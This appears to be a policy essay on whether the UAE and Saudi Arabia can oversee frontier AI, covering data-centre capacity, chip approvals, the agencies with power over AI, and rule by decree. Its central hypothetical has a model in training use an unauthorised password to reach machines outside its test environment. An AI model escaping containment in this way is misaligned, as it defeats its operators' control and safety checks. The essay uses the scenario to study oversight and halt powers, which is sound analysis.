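# Can absolute monarchies credibly oversee frontier AI? The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

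## The two monarchies, the AI on their soil and what oversight would have to do

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are oil-exporting monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula. Their rulers can make law by decree, without the consent of an elected parliament. Both countries are building very large data centres for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the United States has approved sales of the advanced chips that such models need. People elsewhere have a stake in whether these governments can oversee the technology, because the effects of a dangerous model would not stay inside the country that hosts it.

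### Who rules, and how

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own hereditary ruler. Its constitution, adopted provisionally in 1971 and made permanent in 1996, makes the Supreme Council of the seven rulers the highest federal authority. The council elects one of its members president for a five-year term and ratifies federal laws. Each ruler has one vote, but substantive decisions need five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The president has always been the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil. Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed has been ruler of Abu Dhabi and president since 2022, while the ruler of Dubai serves as vice-president and prime minister.

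The UAE's nearest thing to a parliament is the Federal National Council, a 40-member advisory body with some power to delay legislation. The rulers appoint half the members, and voters whom the rulers select elect the other half. The council debates bills and can amend or reject them, but Article 110 of the constitution lets the president and the Supreme Council send a bill back and, if the members persist, enact it over their objections. When the council is not sitting, the cabinet can legislate through the Supreme Council and the president and inform the members afterwards.

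Saudi Arabia has a single monarch, and its basic law is shorter than the UAE's constitution. King Fahd issued the Basic Law of Governance by royal order in 1992. It declares the Quran and the Sunnah (the recorded practice of the Prophet) the country's constitution, reserves the throne for descendants of the kingdom's founder, and gives the king final authority over the judicial, executive and regulatory branches. Laws take effect by royal decree. The king appoints the speaker and 150 members of the Shura Council, which reviews draft laws. If the council disagrees with the cabinet, the king decides. King Salman came to the throne in 2015. His son Mohammed bin Salman, crown prince since 2017 and prime minister since 2022, runs the government from day to day.

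"Absolute monarchy" here means a state whose ruler is not bound by an elected legislature or by courts that can overrule him. Saudi Arabia fits this definition fairly well. Its Basic Law subjects the king to Islamic law, but no institution can enforce that limit. Senior princes once expected him to seek their agreement, but this constraint has weakened a good deal under the present crown prince. The UAE fits less closely, and is more exactly described as a federation of seven absolute monarchies. Its president shares formal power with six other rulers, one of whom can block him. The constitution also lets a Federal Supreme Court review federal laws, though its judges may not be able to use that power against a ruler. The emirates keep every power that the constitution does not assign to the federation, so two levels of government might act on a data centre, although in Abu Dhabi the same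 man heads both.

### What is running and what is on paper

The industry measures AI data centres by the electrical power they draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). The Gulf plans far more capacity than it now has. The Middle East has roughly 1 GW of data-centre capacity of all kinds, with 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported by EnterpriseAM, a regional business news service.

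The largest single plan is in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a 5 GW campus with a first phase of 1 GW (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI group, leads the consortium with American partners. The full campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). G42 is building the first phase, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate it.

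War has changed the design. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites sources who expect the first gigawatt to go ahead where it is, with added protection, and the other four to be built at sites across the country. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

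The first 200 MW was probably not in service by November, though part of it may have started quietly. The same report, from September, had it coming online before the end of 2026. An undated El Colombiano article, *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, describes it as almost finished and cites an executive at a state AI company as saying that work never stopped during the war. In November, Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* still described the site as under construction. That article was otherwise full of good news about Gulf AI, so it would probably have mentioned a switch-on. The year-end target may still be met.

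The clusters already running in the UAE are much smaller. The telecoms company du has a 5.1 MW cluster in Dubai with around 4,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and a newer one of more than 13 MW, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). The company plans a park of up to 1 GW, in phases over five years.

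In Saudi Arabia, nearly all AI work goes through Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), set up in 2025 and owns. Humain's cloud runs on Nvidia's B300 chips and already handles government and business work, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*. A second system, with chips from Nvidia's main American rival, AMD, is also serving customers. Neither launch included a figure for total power. The best clue to Humain's scale is its latest deal with Nvidia, which covers up to 84 MW. The first 14 MW, about 6,000 B300 chips, is due in the last quarter of 2026, and the other 70 MW, about 21,000 next-generation chips, follows from mid-2027.

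Humain and AMD, with the network company Cisco, plan up to 250 MW more from 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). At Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, builders have begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain's company-wide target is 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The 2027 figure is hard to reconcile with the Oxagon timetable, which gives the first tenant its capacity only from the last quarter of that year, so it is best read as an ambition.

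The Oxagon site also shows how many parties can stand between a government and a model. Humain is developing the site with DataVolt, a digital-infrastructure firm that will own and operate it. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Nebius, an international AI cloud company, has a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW. Nebius in turn rents computing to its own customers. Another 50 MW of Humain's new Nvidia chips will go to an American client that the company has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Someone in Riyadh presumably knows who that client is, but it is less certain that anyone there will know what the client runs.

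In 2025 Washington approved purchases by G42 and Humain of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. G42 and its cloud company Core42 have been exempt from needing a licence since July 2026, and the exemption runs until April 2027. Humain still needs one. The approvals don't show how many chips have arrived, but power figures allow a rough estimate of their scale. Humain's 14 MW for 6,000 chips works out at about 2.3 kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment. At that rate 35,000 chips, counting each as a single processor, would use around 80 MW, and the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold about 86,000. Filling that first portion would take well over twice the number of chips approved for G42 in 2025.

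### Training and serving

How these machines are used matters as much as how many there are. In training, thousands of chips work on one job for weeks or months, adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for users.

Everything the companies have described as live in the Gulf looks like serving models or ordinary business computing. Humain's named foreign customer is Adobe, which will use the Saudi machines to caption data. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the purpose of Stargate UAE was to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, which American companies train elsewhere. The Gulf has its own developers, but they did some of their best-known work on other people's machines. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model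 in 2023 on about 4,000 chips in Amazon's cloud. G42 and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English model, on a supercomputer in California. Neither model would count as frontier AI today, and there is no public sign that anyone is training a frontier model in either country.

That could change without much notice, because the same chips do both jobs. A simple calculation shows how little hardware it takes to reach the point where other governments start to pay attention. The time a training run needs is

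time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice).

A B300 can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Humain's first 6,000 chips could perform that many in about three weeks. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, which would take the same 6,000 chips seven months but the 86,000 chips of a full 200 MW only about fifteen days. These are idealised figures, and building a leading model also requires data and staff. Still, the hardware for a training run above the EU threshold is arriving in the Gulf now, and the hardware for a much larger one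 will follow soon.

Spreading the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites would make the largest training runs harder, because chips training one model must constantly exchange results and distance slows that exchange. However, the first gigawatt would stay at one site, which is plenty for such a run.

The stakes for oversight differ between serving a model and training one. When a Gulf data centre serves a model from abroad, the developer has usually tested it already, other governments know that it exists, and copies run in other countries. The host government's concerns are what users do with the model, what happens to their data and whether a thief could copy the model itself. If the host shuts the service down, it moves to another country or local users lose access, and the model keeps running elsewhere. During training, the host may be the only government able to learn that something is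 wrong. Nobody yet knows what the model can do, no outside body has examined it, and stopping the run stops the only copy. Further training of a finished model, for instance by having it practise tasks and rewarding success, falls between these two uses and probably matters sooner than a full training run. Humain's agreement with the French developer Mistral to build "sovereign AI capabilities" in the kingdom could easily come to include such work.

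### What oversight consists of

Oversight means finding out what an AI developer or data-centre operator is doing, setting limits and enforcing them. For frontier AI, this involves five tasks, and a state that cannot do the first will struggle with the other four.

A government has to know that a large training run is under way. It can require developers to report runs above a threshold, as the EU does, or require data-centre operators to identify their large customers. It can also monitor electricity use, though an inspector cannot reliably tell from power consumption alone whether a data centre is training a model or serving users. A state that owns the data centre can also ask its own managers, an advantage most democracies lack.

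The regulator would next have to test the model by giving it tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, or a tendency to evade its operators' instructions. For this it needs specialists, whom it can borrow from abroad, and it must have access to the model before release, ideally during training.

Incident reports cover problems that the tests miss. The engineers on shift will nearly always see a problem before any official does, so the regulator needs a rule that requires the company to report it, and people inside the company need a reason to obey. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

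An overseer also needs the power to issue a halt order, a binding instruction to stop training or running a system. Pausing a training run is technically easy because the software saves the state of the model at regular intervals, so operators can resume later with little loss. The legal part is harder, and elected governments have not settled it either. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model from the market but contains no express power to stop a training run in progress. Last, an overseer has to punish violations with fines, loss of a licence or prosecution. Otherwise, companies will treat the other four duties as optional.

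### What would make it credible

A state can write all five of these into law and still give outsiders no reason to rely on them. Oversight is credible when outsiders have good reason to expect the state to enforce a rule even when doing so harms the ruler's interests. That takes power, willingness and outside visibility. Power means that some official can lawfully and practically stop the machines. Willingness means that the people who hold this power would use it even in those cases. Outside visibility means that foreigners, or at least some independent party, can tell whether they did.

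Absolute monarchies look strong on power, which is the heart of the case for them. Willingness is where the argument lies, and a crude inequality helps to show what it turns on. Suppose a ruler learns that a system may be dangerous. If he is calculating only his own interests, he will order a halt when

pH + qR > C.

Here p is the chance that the system does serious harm, and H is what the ruler would lose from that harm. q is the chance that outsiders find out he let it run, and R is what they would then take away, such as chips, contracts or trust. C is what he would lose by halting it. Visibility lets outsiders judge the ruler's conduct, and by raising q it also gives him a reason to behave better. A ruler who fears for his own country has a large H and may need no outside pressure. This is a serious point in favour of states whose rulers expect to hand them on to their sons.

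The inequality leaves out a lot, including rulers' convictions and reputations, and it assumes that someone has told the ruler the truth about p. A president or prime minister facing an election makes a similar calculation.

### The test case

A hypothetical incident can test these conditions. A year or two from now, the state's own AI company (G42 in Abu Dhabi, say, or Humain in Saudi Arabia) is training a large model in a Gulf data centre. At this stage of training, the model writes programs and uses software tools inside a closed environment, and is rewarded when it completes a task. One night, engineers reading the logs find that the model has exceeded its authorised limits by using a password nobody gave it and reaching machines outside the closed environment. It seems to have done no damage, but the engineers don't know why it happened or whether the model would do it again.

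A pause until morning costs very little, but a longer halt to find the cause will take months, because it means going back to an earlier saved version and redoing the work from there. If 35,000 chips stood idle for three months, at an assumed rental price of three dollars per chip per hour, the company would forgo around $230 million. It could recover some of that by renting the chips out, but it would still lose the time, and its contracts with customers and foreign partners include a launch date.

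This case is deliberately hard. The danger is uncertain, the loss is definite and falls on the state, and nobody outside the building knows there is a decision to make. Almost any government would pass an easier test, such as a foreign tenant with an obviously harmful product, because somebody else would bear the loss. The same case could arise outside a monarchy. A private laboratory in California with the same logs would face the same temptation to fix the password problem and carry on, though it would answer to shareholders rather than a sheikh.

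The shift supervisor can probably pause the job overnight on her own authority, but keeping it stopped for months requires an order signed by someone entitled to do so.

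## Who has the legal power to stop a dangerous AI system

The UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority is the first office to try if the training run is in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister and ruler of Dubai, approved it on 14 June 2026. The official announcement on Zawya, a business news site, calls it "the single national body responsible for data, artificial intelligence and digital government". The Saudi equivalent, in Riyadh, is the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). Whether either could order a halt depends on what orders the law allows it to issue, which companies it covers, and what happens to a company that ignores an order.

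### The UAE: an authority without a published law

The new Authority absorbed three bodies. Two handled the federal government's AI policy and digital services. The third, the UAE Data Office, had never become fully operational, according to *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Authority reports directly to the cabinet, and Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs it. Its job is to lead the national AI strategy, propose legislation, run government data platforms and raise the digital economy's contribution to GDP. It also sets standards for data and AI and ensures "compliance across federal entities".

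Those last four words largely settle the test case, because G42 is an Abu Dhabi company, not a federal entity. An analysis on the legal commentary site Mondaq describes the mandate as mainly directed at the federal government and warns against assuming that the Authority has any enforcement power over private firms. Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* leaves open whether the Authority will be able to make rules, supervise companies or punish them. Morgan Lewis is more hopeful and expects the Authority to take over enforcement of the federal data-protection law. But that law concerns personal data, and the power to enforce it would hardly cover a model that used a stray password to get out of its test environment.

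A founding decree-law could clear this up, and the UAE normally publishes such laws. UAE Legislation, the government's online collection of laws, has one for the National Media Authority that defines the powers of its head and the duties of its secretary-general. As of late November 2026, no comparable text for the AI and Data Authority seemed to be public. The cabinet may still be drafting it, or may have approved it without publishing it. Either way, the engineers in the test case have no text to consult, and outsiders can't tell what the Authority is allowed to do.

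But a published text would not be enough. UAE Legislation also publishes the 2021 decree-law that founded the Data Office, yet that office was still not fully working when the new Authority absorbed it more than four years later.

The federal government has gone further with its own AI. In October 2026 Al Olama described an "agent control tower" for the AI agents, or programs that carry out tasks on their own, that federal bodies use. Every agent must connect to it, and it logs every action and "thought", according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Humans and other agents audit them continuously. Officials have also excluded about 30 per cent of government services from automation because the risk of error was too high. This is the minister's own account, given on a conference panel, but if it is accurate, the UAE already knows how to build part of what the test case needs.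 The engineers in Abu Dhabi found the problem by reading logs, and in a federal ministry somebody outside the team should be reading them too.

Al Olama did not announce any plan to extend the control tower to training runs at G42. Doing so would require a law that covers the company. It would also let a federal office see some of the most valuable technical secrets in Abu Dhabi, which may be harder to achieve than passing the law.

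Without an AI statute, the UAE has to rely on general law. Al Tamimi & Company list the cybercrime law, the penal code and the Civil Transactions Law among the texts that apply to AI, and it is worth trying them on the case:

- The Civil Transactions Law obliges anyone whose act harms another to pay compensation. It has no separate rules for AI, as Khaleej Times' *UAE law* (2026) explains. In the test case the model seems to have done no damage, so there is nobody to compensate and no claim to bring. (Most federal civil law would not apply anyway if the company were registered in a financial free zone, under a decree-law that WAM's *UAE Government issues Federal Decree-Law regarding financial free zones* (2026) describes.)
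- Criminal law looks more promising, since the model did enter machines without permission. If the machines belonged to another firm, prosecutors might open a case and perhaps seize equipment as evidence. If they belonged to the same company, it is hard to see who would complain. It is also unclear that any person committed an offence, because nobody told the model to do it.

So a prosecutor might stop the run, but more or less by accident, and only after hearing about it from someone.

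The UAE also has a Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence, whose principles include safety, accountability and human oversight. Restarting a model that has escaped its restrictions, without knowing why it did so, would be hard to reconcile with human oversight. But the Charter is not binding, so a breach has no legal consequence.

### Abu Dhabi's own council

Abu Dhabi has its own laws in addition to federal law. In January 2024 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, created an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council by law. The council is responsible for developing and implementing policies on research, infrastructure and investment, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. Digital Policy Alert's *Adoption of Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology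 Council*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, also lists financing plans and investment priorities among the council's responsibilities.

These are the tasks of a development agency. Akin's *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC* (2025) does describe the council as having a role in "regulating" AI policy, but a council can regulate policy without having inspectors or imposing fines. Pinsent Masons' *Gulf governments take 'business friendly' approach to AI regulation*, written soon after the council's creation, gives an assessment that still looks fair. The firm thought regulation was unlikely to follow because Abu Dhabi was trying to become an international hub for the technology.

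Yet G42 would probably obey the council faster than any other body. The council's role in "implementing" policy on AI infrastructure is broad enough that its chairman could perhaps use it to tell a data centre to stop operating. His authority would come mostly from who he is, and his ties to G42 raise a separate problem. The official descriptions do not specify any circumstances in which the council would have to act.

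### Saudi Arabia: a clear address and voluntary rules

Saudi Arabia is clearer about which body is responsible. According to a separate analysis on Mondaq, Cabinet Resolution No. 292 of December 2019 made SDAIA the main authority for data and AI, including regulation, development, oversight and coordination across sectors. An engineer at Humain who wanted to report the incident to the government would at least know which agency to contact.

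It is much less clear what SDAIA could do after receiving it. The kingdom had no AI-specific law in May 2026 and had not announced a formal process to make one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. SDAIA's best-known AI rules, its ethics principles, are not binding. Latham & Watkins' *Lexology In Depth Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia* identifies no power to enforce them, except indirectly where a company also broke another law, such as the one on personal data. But a model that learns by writing programs in a closed environment might never process personal data.

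The most relevant recent document is the National Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework. Mondaq dates it to April 2026, while SDAIA announced it on 14 July, according to LexisNexis' *Saudi Arabia national AI risk management framework launched*. The framework covers every public and private organisation in the kingdom and includes general-purpose models, so it would apply to Humain's training run. Organisations repeat five phases: they define the system and its context, identify the risks, assess them, treat them and keep monitoring.

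The framework suits the test case well as a way of thinking. SDAIA defines risk by how likely a harm is, how bad it could be and how uncertain the model's behaviour is. The engineers' ignorance of the cause therefore counts as a risk in itself, whereas the incident might score low under a simpler definition because nothing broke. In the first phase, the company also has to record which uses it allows, where a human must check the system and what would trigger a new risk assessment. If Humain had done this carefully, it would have decided months earlier what to do when a model leaves its environment.

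But Humain would have made that decision alone. Organisations use the framework to write internal policies that fit their own systems and risk tolerance, and it contains no performance benchmarks or model-testing rules. It is also non-binding, according to *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a summary by the consultancy DGA Group, so ignoring it carries no penalty of its own. A company with a high tolerance for risk could follow all five phases, record the incident as acceptable and resume training the same day.

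In April 2026 SDAIA opened a consultation on a stricter text, a draft Responsible AI Policy that would make it the authority responsible for overseeing AI systems. The draft sorts systems into four tiers of risk, from critical to minimal, and SDAIA would publish a register, accredit impact assessments and respond to incident reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation*. Access Partnership, a technology-policy consultancy, also lists requirements on testing, performance monitoring and registration. This is much closer to the oversight that the test case calls for, since SDAIA's role in responding to incident reports implies that someone would have to file them. The draft also suggests that the broad 2019 resolution did not give SDAIA everything it needed.

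It is unclear whether SDAIA has adopted the policy. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy* lists it as "processing consultation", dated 3 May 2026. In July, DGA Group listed it among the policies that Saudi regulators had issued, in a summary that marks several other texts as drafts, so SDAIA may have adopted it in between. The details above come from the draft, and a final version could differ. It is also unclear whether SDAIA could use the policy to halt a training run or to fine a company that refused to stop.

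### When another country's law applies

One Saudi proposal would complicate the test case by handing some of the legal authority to foreigners. In April 2025 the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, the kingdom's telecoms regulator, published a draft Global AI Hub Law. The name is misleading. AI appears specifically only in the title, as the lawyer O'Connell, in *KSA*, points out, and the draft is really about data centres. It would let foreign governments and companies keep data and run services on Saudi soil under foreign law, an arrangement often called a "data embassy". A hub could be a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) sets out three kinds:

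| Type of hub | Who uses it | Which foreign law applies | Treaty with Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for itself only | That country's law, to everything in the hub | Needed |
| Extended | An operator and its subscribers | The law of the country that signed the treaty, to the operator's services | Needed |
| Virtual | Customers of a Saudi provider | The law of an approved foreign state where the customer is based, to the customer's content | Not necessarily |

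Saudi law would still apply if Humain trained its own model in its own building. But if a French developer ran the same job in an extended hub, after France had signed a treaty, French and EU law would govern the service, and the developer would have binding duties that Saudi law does not clearly impose. This could be an improvement for people worried about Saudi oversight. However, a European regulator could not send its own officers into a building near Riyadh, so it would still need Saudi help to shut anything down, and how much help it got would depend on the treaty.

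Virtual hubs are more worrying. Foreign law would apply to the customer's content, and it is debatable whether a half-trained model counts as content. If the customer came from a country with no rules on training, the Saudi provider could argue that foreign law governs the model, while the foreign government could argue that the model is on Saudi territory. The training would break no rules, and no one would have a duty to act.

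The consultation on the draft law ended in May 2025, and a year later Saudi Arabia had not enacted it, according to CMS. If the law is enacted, the details to check are whether Saudi Arabia keeps an emergency power over every hub and whether it must tell the other state when it uses that power.

### Does the ruler's own power make statutes unnecessary?

Neither country's written law provides a clear power to order a halt in the test case. A defender of the Gulf system could reasonably reply that the rulers can act without one. The ruler of Abu Dhabi can stop a data centre with a telephone call, and so can the Saudi king or crown prince. This reserve power exists whether or not any statute mentions it, and a company in Abu Dhabi would not ask for the call's legal basis.

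Speed is only part of the argument. An AI statute has to define in advance what is dangerous, usually with a threshold such as the number of operations used in training, and advances in AI development can make that definition outdated within a couple of years. A ruler's order can cover whatever has just gone wrong. Statutory regulators may also lack the power to act in a particular case, as the European Commission might during a training run. In a monarchy, even guidance can carry more weight than its legal status suggests, because companies know it reflects the ruler's wishes.

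Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) give some support to this last point in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, a study of the AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies. In their account, directives from the top, such as Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan to diversify the economy, drive policy in the Gulf as competition between parties and interest groups does in Western democracies. They call the result "soft regulation", meaning strategies and ethical principles in place of binding rules, and accept that it helps countries innovate quickly. But they doubt that anyone can enforce the principles, and warn of "ethicswashing", the use of ethical language as a substitute for enforcement.

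The defender is right that somebody in each state could stop the machines, perhaps more easily than in most democracies. But the ruler has to learn about the incident, see why it matters and decide to act, either while the run is paused for one night or after it has already resumed.

Consider the route the news would take. The shift supervisor tells the head of the project, who tells the chief executive, who tells the chairman, who tells the ruler. That is four handovers. If each person passes the warning on with a probability of 80 per cent, the chance that it arrives is

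0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

The 80 per cent figure is invented, and the handovers are not independent, since a chief executive who hides bad news tends to hire managers who do the same. But the example illustrates how a fairly honest company can still lose the message more often than not. A duty to report directly to an inspector would cut four handovers to one and save time. If each manager spent a week checking the facts, the ruler would hear after four weeks, while Humain's first 6,000 chips could complete a training run above the EU's threshold in about three.

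The ruler also can't personally judge every odd event in every data centre, since most will turn out to be harmless and he has other duties. He could delegate the job to an official, but he would have to specify which events to look for, what to demand from the company and when to stop a run. Once he has written those rules down and told the companies about them, he has most of what a statute would contain. The reserve power and the statute are therefore less opposed than the defender suggests, because a busy ruler needs rules to use his power at all.

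Rules can also change what happens when nobody acts. If the ruler has only a reserve power to intervene, training resumes unless somebody persuades him to use it. A rule could instead stop training whenever a system escapes a closed environment, and keep it off until an inspector signs a permission to restart. The ruler in either country could still overrule the inspector, and whether anything would restrain him is a separate question. But he would have to make a decision and leave a record of it, whereas with a reserve power he can let training resume by doing nothing.

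A written rule also protects the official who uses it. This matters in both countries because their leaders are currently pushing for rapid AI adoption. The Saudi cabinet has named 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", and SDAIA has drafted an "AI-First" policy that makes adoption a top priority for government bodies, according to DGA Group. The UAE's leadership wants AI agents to deliver half of federal services within two years. Al Olama, who would presumably have to advise on a halt, told the panel in October that the debate should not be about slowing AI down or speeding it up: "That train has left the station." He also called for a firm deadline for global rules, starting with the most extreme risks. A mid-level official who stopped the national AI champion on his own judgement would be taking a large personal risk, but if a decree required him to stop it, he could show the decree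 to his superiors.

Whether a ruler's power to stop an AI system is enough depends on the kind of danger. If a model in Abu Dhabi were attacking a hospital, the ruler would hear within hours and no statute would be needed. But stopping early does the most good when the only sign of danger is a strange log entry, nobody has visibly been harmed and a delay would be expensive. A power with no rules on when to use it, no duty to report and no inspectors will probably not be used in time in such cases.

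### What would count as a pass

The first sign would be a published duty to report. It should define which events must be reported, including a model gaining unauthorised access, even if no damage results. It should also set a deadline in hours or days and cover state-owned companies by name or clear description. Saudi Arabia is closer to this because its draft Responsible AI Policy already has SDAIA responding to incident reports, but the final version would have to include the duty and be binding. The UAE would first need to publish the Authority's decree-law.

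That decree-law, or its Saudi equivalent, should also name the body that receives the report and can order a halt. In the UAE, it would have to settle whether the federal Authority or an Abu Dhabi body makes the final decision about a data centre in Abu Dhabi, because if each expects the other to act, neither may act. The Authority's present role in checking federal entities would not be enough.

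The last requirement is that the authority has actually penalized a company, and which company it penalizes matters more than the amount. Fining a small foreign start-up would show only that the authority can issue a fine. A modest fine on G42 or Humain for reporting an incident three days late, published with the reasons, would be far better evidence, because every engineer at the company would then know that the rule applied to them.

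## How fast rule by decree can act, and on what

Neither country has given any office a clear duty to stop the training run in the test case, but a ruler could impose one faster than most elected leaders could. Laws on AI go out of date quickly, so this speed is the best argument for leaving AI oversight to a monarchy.

### The case for decree

If the president of the UAE responded to the test case by ordering that training may not resume after an escape without an inspector's permission, the cabinet could probably issue the resolution within days. No opposition party or second chamber could delay or weaken it. G42 could complain in private, but, unlike companies in democracies, it couldn't fund candidates or fight the bill in committee. Because one person would decide for the whole government, the ministries in charge of energy, telecoms and security would not spend a year arguing over which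 of them was responsible. If the rule worked badly, for example by stopping training after every harmless software fault, the cabinet could correct it a few weeks later.

The UAE's leaders are proud of this speed. When Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid approved the AI and Data Authority in June 2026, he promised a government that "decides faster, delivers better and never stops improving", according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces formation of UAE's AI and data authority* (2026). He was talking about public services, not safety rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has applied the argument to AI policy, suggesting that the UAE could "lead the discussion" and act as a "regulatory sandbox" for the rest of the world, a place to try out rules before other countries adopt them. OpenAI is due to operate Stargate UAE, so Altman is not neutral, but a small state with a decisive government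 is a sensible place for such experiments.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, accepts part of the case in *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage*, a 2024 article in The Strategist that discusses Altman's remark. She thinks authoritarian governments can direct money, data and state companies towards a single goal, and that democracies cannot copy the UAE's approach. But she doesn't think good regulation explains much of this advantage.

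### What the comparison with Kuwait measured

The best evidence in favour of rule by decree comes from comparing the UAE with Kuwait, another rich Gulf monarchy, where several bodies share power over digital policy. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) examines why the UAE had put AI into hundreds of public services while Kuwait had hardly got beyond trials. The researchers collected 62 public documents, studied two Emirati projects (Dubai's digital-government programme and an AI university in Abu Dhabi) and interviewed 39 officials, experts and others, 20 in Kuwait and 19 in the UAE. They sorted this material into rules about who may decide, how they decide, and how staff carry out the decision. Their measures of success included working hours saved, cost per transaction and the number of agencies sharing data.

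They attribute the gap to four mechanisms that reinforce each other:

- The UAE concentrates authority in one chain of command, whereas a Kuwaiti project may need approval from the cabinet, parliament and two agencies. An Emirati adviser told the researchers: "When the AI Office says 'connect', ministries ask 'by when', not 'why.'"
- Emirati officials expect fines if they miss a deadline for linking their systems. Kuwaiti officials get "letters of concern".
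- Emirati leaders talk about growth and happiness when they talk about AI, and their Kuwaiti counterparts prefer to test a system before they trust it.
- Dubai's agencies must put the savings from one AI project into the next, but in Kuwait unspent technology budgets lapse at the end of the year.

The results look impressive if the agencies' own figures are right. Dubai reports that its programme saved 7.7 million hours of staff time, and that a package of services for employers of domestic workers cut processing time from about 30 days to five.

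The second mechanism, credible sanctions, is weaker than the researchers suggest. The UAE's 2021 data-protection law, which they treat as a main source of those sanctions, sets no fines and exempts government bodies, according to Eduverse's *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law (Federal Decree-Law 45/2021)*, a page on a small unofficial site that works from the Arabic text. The researchers describe the fines as automatic and say the law covers the public sector. A lawyers' guide, Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), also lists the exemption and explains that the cabinet has to decide the penalties. The UAE's cybercrime law may supply some of the missing threat, and officials may also have obeyed because they wrongly believed the data law imposed fines. One interviewee said citizens took up digital services quickly because they "assume" the data law protects them, which would mean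 that some of the UAE's speed depends on a misunderstanding of the law.

The Kuwaiti interviews are also hard to interpret because the emir dissolved parliament in May 2024, three months before they began, and suspended it for up to four years. Interviewees who complained about parliamentary scrutiny may have had earlier projects in mind. But the interviews ran until May 2025, and interviewees still described gridlock. This suggests that rivalry between ministries and agencies, which can be widespread even without elections, mattered at least as much as parliament did.

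Even if all four mechanisms work, they explain only how a state gets AI into use. In this study, a project succeeds when it moves from a trial to a working service, so a ministry that shut down a chatbot for giving dangerous advice would have counted as a failure, if it had counted at all. The study describes no case in which the UAE stopped a system that its leaders wanted. Officials who obey an order to adopt AI usually gain a bigger budget and their superiors' approval, unlike those who try to halt a project.

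Kuwait's many signatures may also be worth more for safety than for efficiency. Suppose that each of four offices has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a danger and acting on it, and that they judge independently. If any one of them can block a launch, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76,

compared with 0.3 for a single office. But if the system is already running and all four have to sign an order to stop it, the chance falls to 0.3⁴, or less than one per cent. So it makes sense to spread out the power to approve a large training run and to concentrate the power to stop one. Nothing prevents a monarchy from doing both, although the UAE's record so far is mostly of concentrating the power to approve.

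Albous and colleagues take a similar view of what the UAE lacks. They would keep its speed but add an independent audit office that has its own budget and reports publicly each year to the Federal National Council. They also want yearly outside audits of high-risk government systems and published reviews of serious failures.

### A two-year deadline and a five-year delay

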